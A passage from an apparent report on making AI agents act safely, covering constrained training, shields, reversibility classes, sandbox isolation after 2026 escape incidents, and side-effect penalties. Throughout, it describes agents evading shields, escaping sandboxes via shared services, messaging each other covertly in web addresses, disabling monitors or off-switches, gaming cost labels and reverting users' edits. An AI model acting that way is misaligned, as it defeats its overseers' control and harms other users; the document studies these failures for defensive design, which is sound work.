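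With high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting, which is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on average harm. The guarantee holds only if the designers supply a safe starting point and a correct assumption about how quickly the result can change as the setting changes. SafeOpt also can't cross an unsafe region to reach a better safe one.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that methods of this kind usually handle only a few parameters and ignore how one action changes the situation for the next. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extends the idea to sequences of actions. According to Entezami and colleagues, the agent explores the part of the environment it can reach safely and uses noisy measurements to become confident about states and actions it hasn't tried.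 A later extension to continuous environments needed someone to reset the system by hand at every step.

These methods suit quantities that change smoothly, such as gigabytes cleared or the slope of a crater, but not the effects of most shell commands.

### Exploring from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues combine several of these ideas in an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts with a safe but poorly performing *prior policy*, which designers can train in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent also learns a model of its environment, including how uncertain each prediction is.

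Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. If the total is below the budget $d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over. For example, if the budget is 5 and the cost so far is 2, the agent takes an action with an estimate of 2, but the prior policy takes over if the estimate is 3.5.

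The agent tries riskier behaviour in its learned model, where mistakes cause no real harm. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the agent then receives the reward the prior policy would be expected to earn from that point. This encourages the agent to find safe behaviour that beats the prior policy. A bonus for uncertain situations leads the agent to collect data that will improve the model, and a better model lets it act freely more often.

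Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. The $\delta$ accounts for the risk that the agent's model is wrong. The budget limits only the average cost, so with a budget of 0.1 the coding agent could still delete the cache in one episode out of ten. The proof requires a safe prior policy, a model with accurate error ranges, and known bounds on how sharply the environment and costs can change. The agent also becomes nearly as good as the best safe policy over time, a result that earlier safety guarantees often did not include.

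The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including some from Safety Gym, whose physics differed from that of the simulator used to train the prior policy. SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout learning in all five. Its final reward was at least as high as that of every other method that stayed within the limit. They then trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within its limit and ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward. Wendl and colleagues leave two harder problems open: guaranteeing that an agent avoids particular states with high probability, and learning without resets. The coding agent faces both, because it must avoid losing the cache, which a reset doesn't restore.

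Applying any of these methods to the shared server would take some knowledge that its designers may not have:

| Method | What the theory promises | What the coding agent's designers would need |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | Average cost within the limit once training converges | A reliable count of deletions |
| CPO | A bounded overshoot after each update | The same count and a starting policy within the limit |
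| Recovery RL | No formal guarantee | Examples of cache losses and a way to avert them |
| SafeOpt | No unsafe tests, with high probability | A safe setting and a bound on how fast harm grows |
| SOOPER | Average cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability | A safe policy and an accurate model of the server's uncertainty |

### Constrained training for language models

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) adds a Lagrangian to the group-relative training common for language models. The method marks each rollout 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the limit is the share of rollouts allowed to break the rule.

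Combining reward and cost is tricky because group-relative training divides scores by their standard deviation. For example, in a group of eight rollouts, one might delete the cache and pass while the other seven leave it alone and fail. The cost has a weight of $w$ and the reward a weight of $1-w$. The table shows the deleting rollout's advantage under two methods.

| Weight on cost | Combine first, then standardize | Standardize each, then combine |
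|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.40 | +2.65 | +0.53 |
| 0.49 | +2.65 | +0.05 |
| 0.51 | −2.65 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 | −2.65 | −0.53 |

If training combines the scores before standardizing them, raising the weight has no effect until it passes 0.5, when the advantage reverses. Girgis and colleagues recommend standardizing each score first, so that the advantage changes gradually with the weight. Neither method helps if all eight rollouts delete the cache, because identical costs contribute nothing to any advantage.

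In a small grid world with a 1 per cent limit on violations, combining first pushed violations close to zero early in training and kept them there, while standardizing first let them rise towards the limit. Girgis and colleagues count the second result as a success because the agent used its allowance and training was more stable. If violations cannot be undone, designers might prefer the agent that kept them close to zero.

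They also trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan car journeys, aiming for 99 per cent compliance with each of three safety rules. The table gives results on test scenes from real driving. "Ordinary GRPO" means training directly on the overall score, and PPO-Lagrangian applies a multiplier to PPO, an older training algorithm.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary GRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Constrained GRPO |
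|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No collision at fault | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| Stayed on drivable ground | 78.9% | 80.0% | 89.1% | 92.8% |
| Drove in the right direction | 97.8% | 94.7% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Progress along the route | 0.836 | 0.944 | 0.721 | 0.796 |
| Overall score | 0.651 | 0.612 | 0.737 | 0.774 |

Ordinary training increased progress but also collisions, while both constrained methods improved compliance but reduced progress. Constrained GRPO still missed all three targets, though only narrowly for direction. In harder synthetic scenes, its compliance fell to between 83 and 90 per cent. A trained model may therefore fail to meet a limit written into its training objective, especially in unfamiliar situations.

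*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on an agent that acts through language. In a simulated general practice, the agent questions patients, examines them, orders tests, and then either treats them or refers them to a specialist. Failing to refer a patient who needs a specialist incurs a safety cost. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a constraint on this cost.

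| Measure | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct diagnosis | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Necessary referrals missed | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Unnecessary referrals | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |

The test set had 201 patients who needed a referral, so the constraint's advantage over ordinary training amounts to about three patients. Chen and colleagues capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, which also limited how heavily training could penalize violations of the constraint. They conclude that the result is far from clinically acceptable.

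### Who labels the costs

All these methods depend on a person or program recognizing harm. Chen and colleagues had unusually good labels, because two senior physicians had checked each case and a program could compare the agent's decision with the correct one. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots controlled by vision-language models, estimates costs from a learned simulation of the robot's surroundings. This avoids real accidents, but the estimates are only as accurate as the simulation.

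Agents that use software tools seldom have such labels. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) says that the correct action at each step is usually unknown, so it uses a language model to judge the whole rollout. *RUBAS* (2026) scores rollouts on helpfulness and on whether the agent chose safe tools, gave them safe inputs and responded safely. It reports better safety on several benchmarks without a loss of usefulness. Both methods put safety into the reward and set no separate limit on harm.

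Work on chatbots shows that the form of a label can cause errors. Safe RLHF, a 2023 Lagrangian method for training helpful and harmless chatbots, trains a cost model on pairs of answers in which people mark the more harmful one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that such a model can rate a safe answer as unsafe because it was slightly worse than another safe answer, so it trains on labels of "harmful" or "harmless" instead. For the coding agent, comparing two rollouts wouldn't show whether both had deleted something important.

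A constraint can also limit something other than harm. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) applies a CPO-style update to language-model agents, with a guarantee on how often the agent's set of answers includes the correct one.

On the shared server, a program could easily label deletions by listing the cache files before and after each rollout. Wendl and colleagues argue that separating cost from reward stops agents from earning a high score through harmful behaviour, but this is true only of harm that the cost function counts. If the program checks only whether the files exist, an agent can overwrite them with empty files and free the same disk space at zero cost.

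## Blocking, containing and undoing dangerous actions

A constraint in the training objective can make cache deletions rarer, but it can't block an individual deletion. That requires a check on each command before the server runs it. A *shield* is a component that checks every proposed action and blocks or replaces those it classes as unsafe.

### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute a shield that provably keeps an agent to a safety rule while it learns. In their running example, the agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and has to learn which water levels save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

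Building the shield takes four steps:

1. The designers write a rough model of the dangerous part of the environment. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, a closed one lets in none, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The model leaves out energy use, which has no bearing on overflow.
2. They state the safety rule in a form that a program can check. Here the level must stay above 0 and below 100, and the valve must keep each setting for three seconds.
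3. A program treats the problem as a game against the worst behaviour the model allows. It finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule for ever. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
4. In each state, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another of these safe states. If the agent proposes anything else, the shield substitutes an allowed action.

Because of the third step, the shield can act before anything goes wrong. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment but could bring the tank to 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

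Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. The shields took two seconds or less to compute in every case except Seaquest, for which they report no time. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when the submarine must surface, and this didn't lower the agent's score.

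The shield's guarantee holds only if its model of the tank is accurate. If a burst pipe let in 3 litres per second, more than the model allows for, the tank could overflow even with the shield working as designed.

### Whether the agent learns to be safe

When a shield replaces an action, the training algorithm still needs a reward for the action the agent proposed. It can assign a penalty, which teaches the agent to stop proposing that action, although the final policy may still contain some unsafe choices. Or it can assign the reward the replacement earned. The agent then has no reason to change, because the shield turns each bad proposal into a safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

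Replacing a dangerous action with a safe one could teach a language model to take the dangerous action. Suppose a wrapper around a coding agent's command line silently turns "empty the shared cache" into "delete your own build files", and the tests pass. Training then reinforces the whole rollout, including the command to empty the shared cache, so the model may empty the cache when someone later runs it without the wrapper.

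A penalty avoids this but gives the agent a reason to get around the shield, as with the interruptions described earlier. On a command line, the agent might only need to write the delete command in a form the shield doesn't recognize.

### Shields that allow some risk

An exact shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely the violation is. On a real server, it would block almost every action, since even a routine restart occasionally fails.

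Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare risks instead. For each action $a$ in state $s$, a program computes $\text{risk}(s,a)$, the lowest probability of disaster that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield allows the action if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a'} \text{risk}(s,a')$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. At 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it blocks nothing. Suppose the coding agent has three commands, with a 2, 3 and 10 per cent risk of losing the logs. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows anything up to 4 per cent, so it blocks only the last. If the safest command carried a risk of 30 per cent, the same shield would allow up to 60 per cent.

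The researchers tried this on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while avoiding ghosts. They modelled the ghosts' behaviour from small mazes and computed risks over the next ten steps. The table shows the share of games won during 300 episodes of training.

| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
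| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

Looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to keep the player from being encircled by three or four ghosts. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340, because the player survived longer. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16 to 71 per cent.

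These shields don't guarantee any overall level of safety, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Suppose every task ends with a restart that has an unavoidable 10 per cent chance of losing the logs. Before the restart, the agent can take shortcuts that each carry another 10 per cent chance. Taking one shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk to 19 per cent. With $\delta = 0.5$ the shield allows up to 20 per cent, so it permits the shortcut. If the logs survive, the shield applies the same test to the next shortcut from the new state, without adding up the risks already taken. An agent that takes two shortcuts has a 27 per cent chance of losing the logs, and one that takes ten has a 69 per cent chance.

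Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always keep every policy's total risk within a limit without interfering with policies that already meet it. Suppose a task is assigned to server A or server B with equal probability, and the designers accept a 50 per cent chance of losing the logs. An agent that wipes the logs on only one of the servers meets the limit, but an agent that wipes them on whichever server it gets breaks it. When an agent tries to wipe the logs on A, the shield has no evidence of what it would have done on B. If the shield allows the command on both servers, it permits the policy that breaks the limit. If it blocks the command on either server, it interferes with an agent that would wipe the logs only there.

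Their alternative keeps the guarantee by giving the agent less freedom. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. Between episodes, it adds choices the agent has proposed, after checking that even the worst policy it would then allow stays within the limit. The shield becomes more permissive with experience, but it may need a very large record of past choices, and it still needs a model of the environment.

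### Rules for a system nobody can model

Nobody has a complete model of a server on which an agent can install and run any program, but some rules can be enforced without one. Ordinary file permissions can stop the coding agent from deleting anything outside its project folder, without anyone having to predict what each command will do. However, they also stop it from clearing the cache when it should.

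Checking the text of commands is more flexible but less reliable. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn that a database query beginning with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, can still call functions that change data.

Designers can also write a few rules by hand. In *Adaptive Security Policy Management in Cloud Environments Using Reinforcement Learning*, Saqib, Yashu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to adjust security settings on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. It could block traffic, restrict a user's permissions or cut a machine off from the network, so a bad choice could lock out the administrators. The researchers restricted dangerous actions, including by forbidding the agent to delete all the firewall rules. People also checked its actions early in its training on real cloud machines.

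Saqib and colleagues report no lockouts or catastrophic changes once the guardrails were in place. They don't compare this with an unguarded agent, so the result doesn't show how much harm the guardrails prevented. The guardrail on the firewall is also narrow. An agent could obey it while deleting all but one of the firewall's rules, or while adding a rule that locks everyone out. Human reviewers can catch such cases, but they can't check every step of a training run that lasts tens of thousands of steps.

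### Learning the way back

If designers can't list the dangerous actions, an agent might learn which actions it can undo. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover needed a map to work out whether it could return. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) had agents learn through practice whether they could return.

The agent learns two policies together. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy tries to bring the environment back to its starting condition, earning more reward the closer it gets. Before each forward action, the agent checks $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, the return it expects the reset policy to earn afterwards. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, this is the estimated probability of getting back. If $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is below a threshold, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, the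 agent can safely move further from the starting condition.

In a grid world with squares the agent couldn't leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of *hard resets*, in which someone has to restore the environment from outside, by 78 per cent, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. In a puck-pushing task, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many hard resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated cheetah running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a higher reward, because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom.

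The method didn't eliminate hard resets. Early in training the reset policy's estimates are poor, so the agent still falls off cliffs. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained several estimates at once. The most cautious version aborts if any of them is too low, but it may explore too little.

For the coding agent, the result would depend on how the reset reward defines a return to the starting state. If it compared only the project's own files, emptying the shared cache would look reversible.

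Another approach, from *There Is No Turning Back*, estimates reversibility without learning to reset. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), this approach trains a classifier to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. The examples come from the agent's own history, within a limited window of time. Breaking a vase looks irreversible if the vase is whole first in every example, while shutting a door looks reversible if the door is open first in about half of them.

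*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the fixed window, which misses recoveries that take longer, and the single threshold for every situation. It proposes a running estimate over an adjustable number of steps and an explicit rollback operation.

Reversible changes can still do lasting harm. If a nightly job rebuilds the package cache, the agent's history shows the cache alternating between full and empty, so emptying it looks reversible. But the rebuild doesn't reverse the job failures that the empty cache caused during the day.

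### Snapshots and staged deletion

On a computer, engineers can often make actions reversible. A *snapshot* saves the contents of a disk or database at one moment. *Staged deletion* moves a file to a holding area and erases it only after a delay, perhaps a week, so that someone has time to object.

Holding areas and snapshots work poorly when the disk is full. A file moved to a holding area on the same disk takes up as much room as before, and many snapshot systems also keep deleted data on the original disk. The coding agent could "delete" the forty-gigabyte cache, gain no space and still fail its tests. It would then have a reason to empty the holding area or remove the snapshots, so the saved copies need to be on storage that the agent can't erase.

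Restoring a snapshot can itself destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, then played the part of a colleague by editing another paragraph, and then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edit in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one removed only the agent's edit. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

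They found similar problems in Git, a program for tracking versions of code, where undoing the latest commit removed a colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. In a database, dropping a table the agent had created erased a row someone had since added, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

Waghmare and Sufi propose sorting agents' actions into five *reversibility classes*. The examples in the last column apply their definitions to the shared server.

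| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | List the files in the cache |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore a saved state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Delete the agent's own packages, which take ten minutes to rebuild |
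| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Stop a service that others use |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act alone | Email the logs to an outsider |

An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and a tool the system doesn't recognize counts as R4. A backup can lower an edit to R1 only if the software confirms the saved copy before the edit runs.

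The researchers rated 536 tools available to agents. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 (57 per cent) in R4. These ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI, he agreed with 75 and gave 67 a higher class. The two sets of ratings rested on different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which suggests that the classes need sharper definitions before different companies can apply them consistently.

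Asking for approval also takes people's time. In a replay of 1,209 harmless recorded sessions, a version of the policy would have paused for approval 1,904 times. Of the 770 sessions that had succeeded, only 119 would have run without a pause.

### What no snapshot reverses

A snapshot restores only what was on the saved system. If the coding agent emails the logs to an outsider, deleting the sent message doesn't remove the recipient's copy, and the recipient may still remember what the logs said. If the agent posts a secret key in public, the owner can cancel the key and issue another, which stops further use of the old key but can't recover data that somebody has already taken.

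Restoring the agent itself to an earlier checkpoint can make things worse. If the agent sent a message after that checkpoint, it has no record of doing so and may send the message again. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that keeps a record of irreversible effects and uses it to limit what a restored agent can retry.

Since nobody can undo a leak, their software tries to prevent one. Once an agent has read any data in a session, the software treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This rule would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 recorded attacks where the researchers could identify it. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have caught 18. It would have missed the other 11 because it doesn't count fetching a web page as a possible leak.

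This caution is reasonable because a request for a web page can carry information in its address. OpenAI found agents in training doing much the same by leaving messages for one another in web addresses on a shared index page.

### Training in a sandbox

Because some actions can't be undone, developers normally train agents in sandboxes. OpenAI's are virtual computers in the cloud that run the model's commands.

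A sandbox for the coding agent would contain real copies of the code, the tests and the installed packages, but no real passwords. It would replace anything that reaches other people, such as email, payments and cloud accounts, with a mock version that returns plausible answers. The sandbox should also imitate the other jobs that use the cache, and the grader should count their failures. Otherwise the agent learns in training that emptying the cache is harmless.

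The cloud-security project by Saqib and colleagues shows one way to decide when an agent may use real systems. Their agent did most of its learning in a simulator. At certain milestones, they ran it for a few episodes in an AWS environment built for the experiment, which had real cloud machines but no production resources. Developers of a coding agent could likewise start in a simulator and then move to an isolated test environment. They could then give the finished model access to live systems only with narrow permissions and approval for actions in R3 and R4.

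Isolation is hard to maintain when sandboxes share a service. Suppose one agent in 10,000 finds a flaw that lets it out. If the sandboxes are fully separate, each escape affects only one sandbox. If 20,000 agents share a package server that has the flaw, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one finds it, and that agent can leave instructions for all the others. In OpenAI's case, the package server also had internet access so that it could download software, and agents made it forward their own requests. Blocking a sandbox's direct internet connection does little if the agent can reach the internet through another service.

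If a monitor runs inside the agent's sandbox, an agent that gains administrator rights can stop it or edit its records. It is safer to run the monitor on another machine, record network traffic outside the sandbox, and send logs to storage the agent can't alter.

### The isolation changes of 2026

After the incidents of that summer, Anthropic said it had relied largely on a single layer of protection for its evaluations, the configuration of the test environment. Additional layers help only if they fail separately. If one evaluation in 100 leaves the network open by mistake and a monitor misses one escape in 100, both failures should occur together about once in 10,000 evaluations. But if the escape also disables the monitor, the monitor adds almost no protection.

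Anthropic now asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow several practices, which it also follows itself:

- By default, a cybersecurity test runs without internet access. The sandbox connects only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside it.
- Testers check the isolation before every evaluation. They also have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
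- They confirm that each task is solvable, because agents facing impossible tasks tend to look for other routes.
- They phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

A search of Anthropic's recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking through Anthropic's sandbox tools to reach forbidden outside systems. The search found configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. In a wider security effort that began in April, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, required internal services to verify one another's identity, and retired some shared services.

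OpenAI adopted similar principles. It is building stronger sandboxes for code written by models and for ordinary software that a model's output might compromise. It has added network controls so that breaking into one service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It is also investing in using its own models to continuously attack these boundaries in simulation.

Both companies accepted delays to make these changes. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and kept some closed until people could review them. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Neither announcement gives escape rates before and after the changes, so we can't yet say how much safer the new sandboxes are.

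## Changing what is rewarded

A shield can stop the coding agent from emptying the shared cache, but as long as the reward favours emptying it, the agent can earn more reward by getting around the shield. Designers can remove this incentive by changing the reward. If they penalise each kind of damage separately, they have to anticipate every kind, including damage to the cache, the logs and the monitor. Some researchers have therefore looked for a single penalty that covers side effects in general.

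### A price on lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the *baseline* state that the designers compare the real state with, $d$ measures how much the two differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

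One simple choice for $d$ is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But then any irreversible act costs the maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages over all the states the agent might want to reach:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; R(s' \to x_i) - R(s \to x_i)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $x_1$ to $x_N$ are all the possible states, and $R(s \to x)$ is how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. In the simplest version, $R(s \to x)$ is 1 if the agent can eventually reach $x$ and 0 if it can't.

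Suppose the shared server has four possible states, depending on whether the cache is intact and whether the tests pass. If the agent can also make room by clearing its own build files, which it can rebuild, it can reach all four from the starting state. Once it empties the cache, it can reach only the two states with an empty cache, so $d_{RR}$ is 0.5. Passing the tests by emptying the cache is then worth $1 - 0.5\beta$, while passing them by clearing the build files is worth 1, so even a small $\beta$ favours clearing the build files.

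If emptying the cache is the only way to pass the tests, the agent could never have reached the state where the cache is intact and the tests pass. Emptying the cache then makes only one of the four states newly unreachable, and the penalty falls to $0.25\beta$. Emptying it still scores better than failing the tests unless $\beta$ is above 4.

The measure also gives every state the same weight. If the server held an irreplaceable but useless scratch file, deleting it would cut off half the reachable states, just as losing the cache does. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, which would require some of the work that a general penalty was meant to avoid.

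*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) considers goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and charge it for changing how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

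$Q_i$ is the return the agent could get on auxiliary reward $i$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The method relies on different goals needing many of the same things. A broken machine in a factory makes many products harder to make, probably including the one the designers want. In small gridworlds, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect that was being tested.

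### Choosing the baseline

A badly chosen baseline can teach the agent to interfere with other people or undo its own work.

If the baseline is the *starting state*, the agent is penalized even for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. The customer eating the sushi would be irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt to avoid the penalty. On the shared server, the same penalty would give the coding agent a reason to block a colleague's scheduled clean-up.

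An *inaction* baseline compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This removes the agent's reason to obstruct others but gives it a reason to *offset* its own actions. In another of the paper's examples, the agent gets a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the penalty keeps growing while the vase is intact. The agent therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, where it will break. Similarly, a coding agent asked to rescue a folder from tonight's clean-up could rescue it, collect the reward and then delete it.

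*Stepwise inaction* compares each action with doing nothing for just that step. The agent is penalized for a change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later. But this comparison can miss delayed effects, such as when a command schedules the cache for deletion at midnight. To catch them, designers have to simulate what happens next with and without the command.

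Delayed effects matter for oversight too. Suppose an auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Staying on forever is then worth 250. If the agent can still disable its off-switch on the next step, waiting is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. Simulating inaction until shutdown shows the true difference between disabling the switch and doing nothing.

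It also matters whether the penalty counts gains. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes *better* able to reach other states and pursue other goals, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. AUP charges for changes in either direction. Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds:

| Agent | Doesn't wedge a crate in a corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Keeps a rescued vase safe | Doesn't block a moving pallet |
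|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, no simulation of later steps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

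Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalized gains. The table is therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for using auxiliary rewards instead of reachable states.

The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world. Developers of a coding agent could instead run a command in one copy of the server and do nothing in another, but the copies would have to include other people's jobs. Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road crashes if its driver stops steering, so a penalty measured against inaction wouldn't discourage spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, doing nothing halfway through a software upgrade may leave a server broken, and the penalty might then fail to discourage lesser damage.

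A strong penalty can also prevent useful work. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary reward. The net reward for finishing is therefore $1-\lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes. Penalizing gains also discourages improvements, such as installing a tool that makes many later tasks easier.

### SafeLife

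Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). Its grid follows Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent gets a reward for creating or removing certain cells. The grid also contains green patterns that don't affect the reward, and the agent can destroy them by placing a single cell nearby. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs these patterns.

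Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with a single auxiliary reward. They trained a small network to compress the agent's observations into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with ordinary PPO training, which had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
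|---|---:|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty for every changed cell often reduced side effects further on the three static tasks, but it also reduced reward. On the fourth task, where the grid changed by itself, an agent with this penalty usually earned no reward. AUP avoided this problem but needed careful tuning. Raising its penalty from the usual strength of 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher settings the agent stopped moving.

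AUP doesn't make the learning itself safe. The agent moved at random for its first 100,000 steps, and the penalty usually took effect only after 1.1 million. On a live server, the agent could have emptied the cache long before then. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it can still make damaging mistakes during training. They also tested the agents on the same grids they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of grids, although AUP still caused fewer than PPO.

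Training for longer doesn't reliably reduce side effects. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh trained agents in SafeLife without a side-effect penalty. Going from 5 million to 30 million steps raised a deep Q-network's success rate from 4 to 30 per cent, but its side-effect score also rose slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25. PPO's side-effect score fell from 0.32 to 0.24 over the same range, though not steadily. PPO did the most damage in episodes where it earned middling rewards, perhaps because it had only partly learned the task. Agents that explored more of the grid also tended to do more damage, though the layout of the grids affected both exploration and damage.

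*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function to replace the Q-values in AUP. It also adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. A language model could in principle supply the scores, but the scores would reflect only the side effects the model recognized.

### Protecting a user's edits

Companies that train coding agents have described rewards that target specific kinds of damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user had edited files while the model was working. A model might treat such an edit as an error and reset the files. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning rollouts, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.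 It also added instructions to its command-line product for the model to clarify conflicts with the user before proceeding.

The simulated user matters as much as the reward. If nobody else edits the files during training, careless and careful rollouts score the same, and the model learns nothing about sharing a workspace. The equivalent for the cache would be adding simulated colleagues whose jobs fail when it disappears.

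OpenAI built a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. According to the results reprinted by OwnYourAI, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, up from 0.76 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the improvement but noted that the model still failed in 12 per cent of cases.

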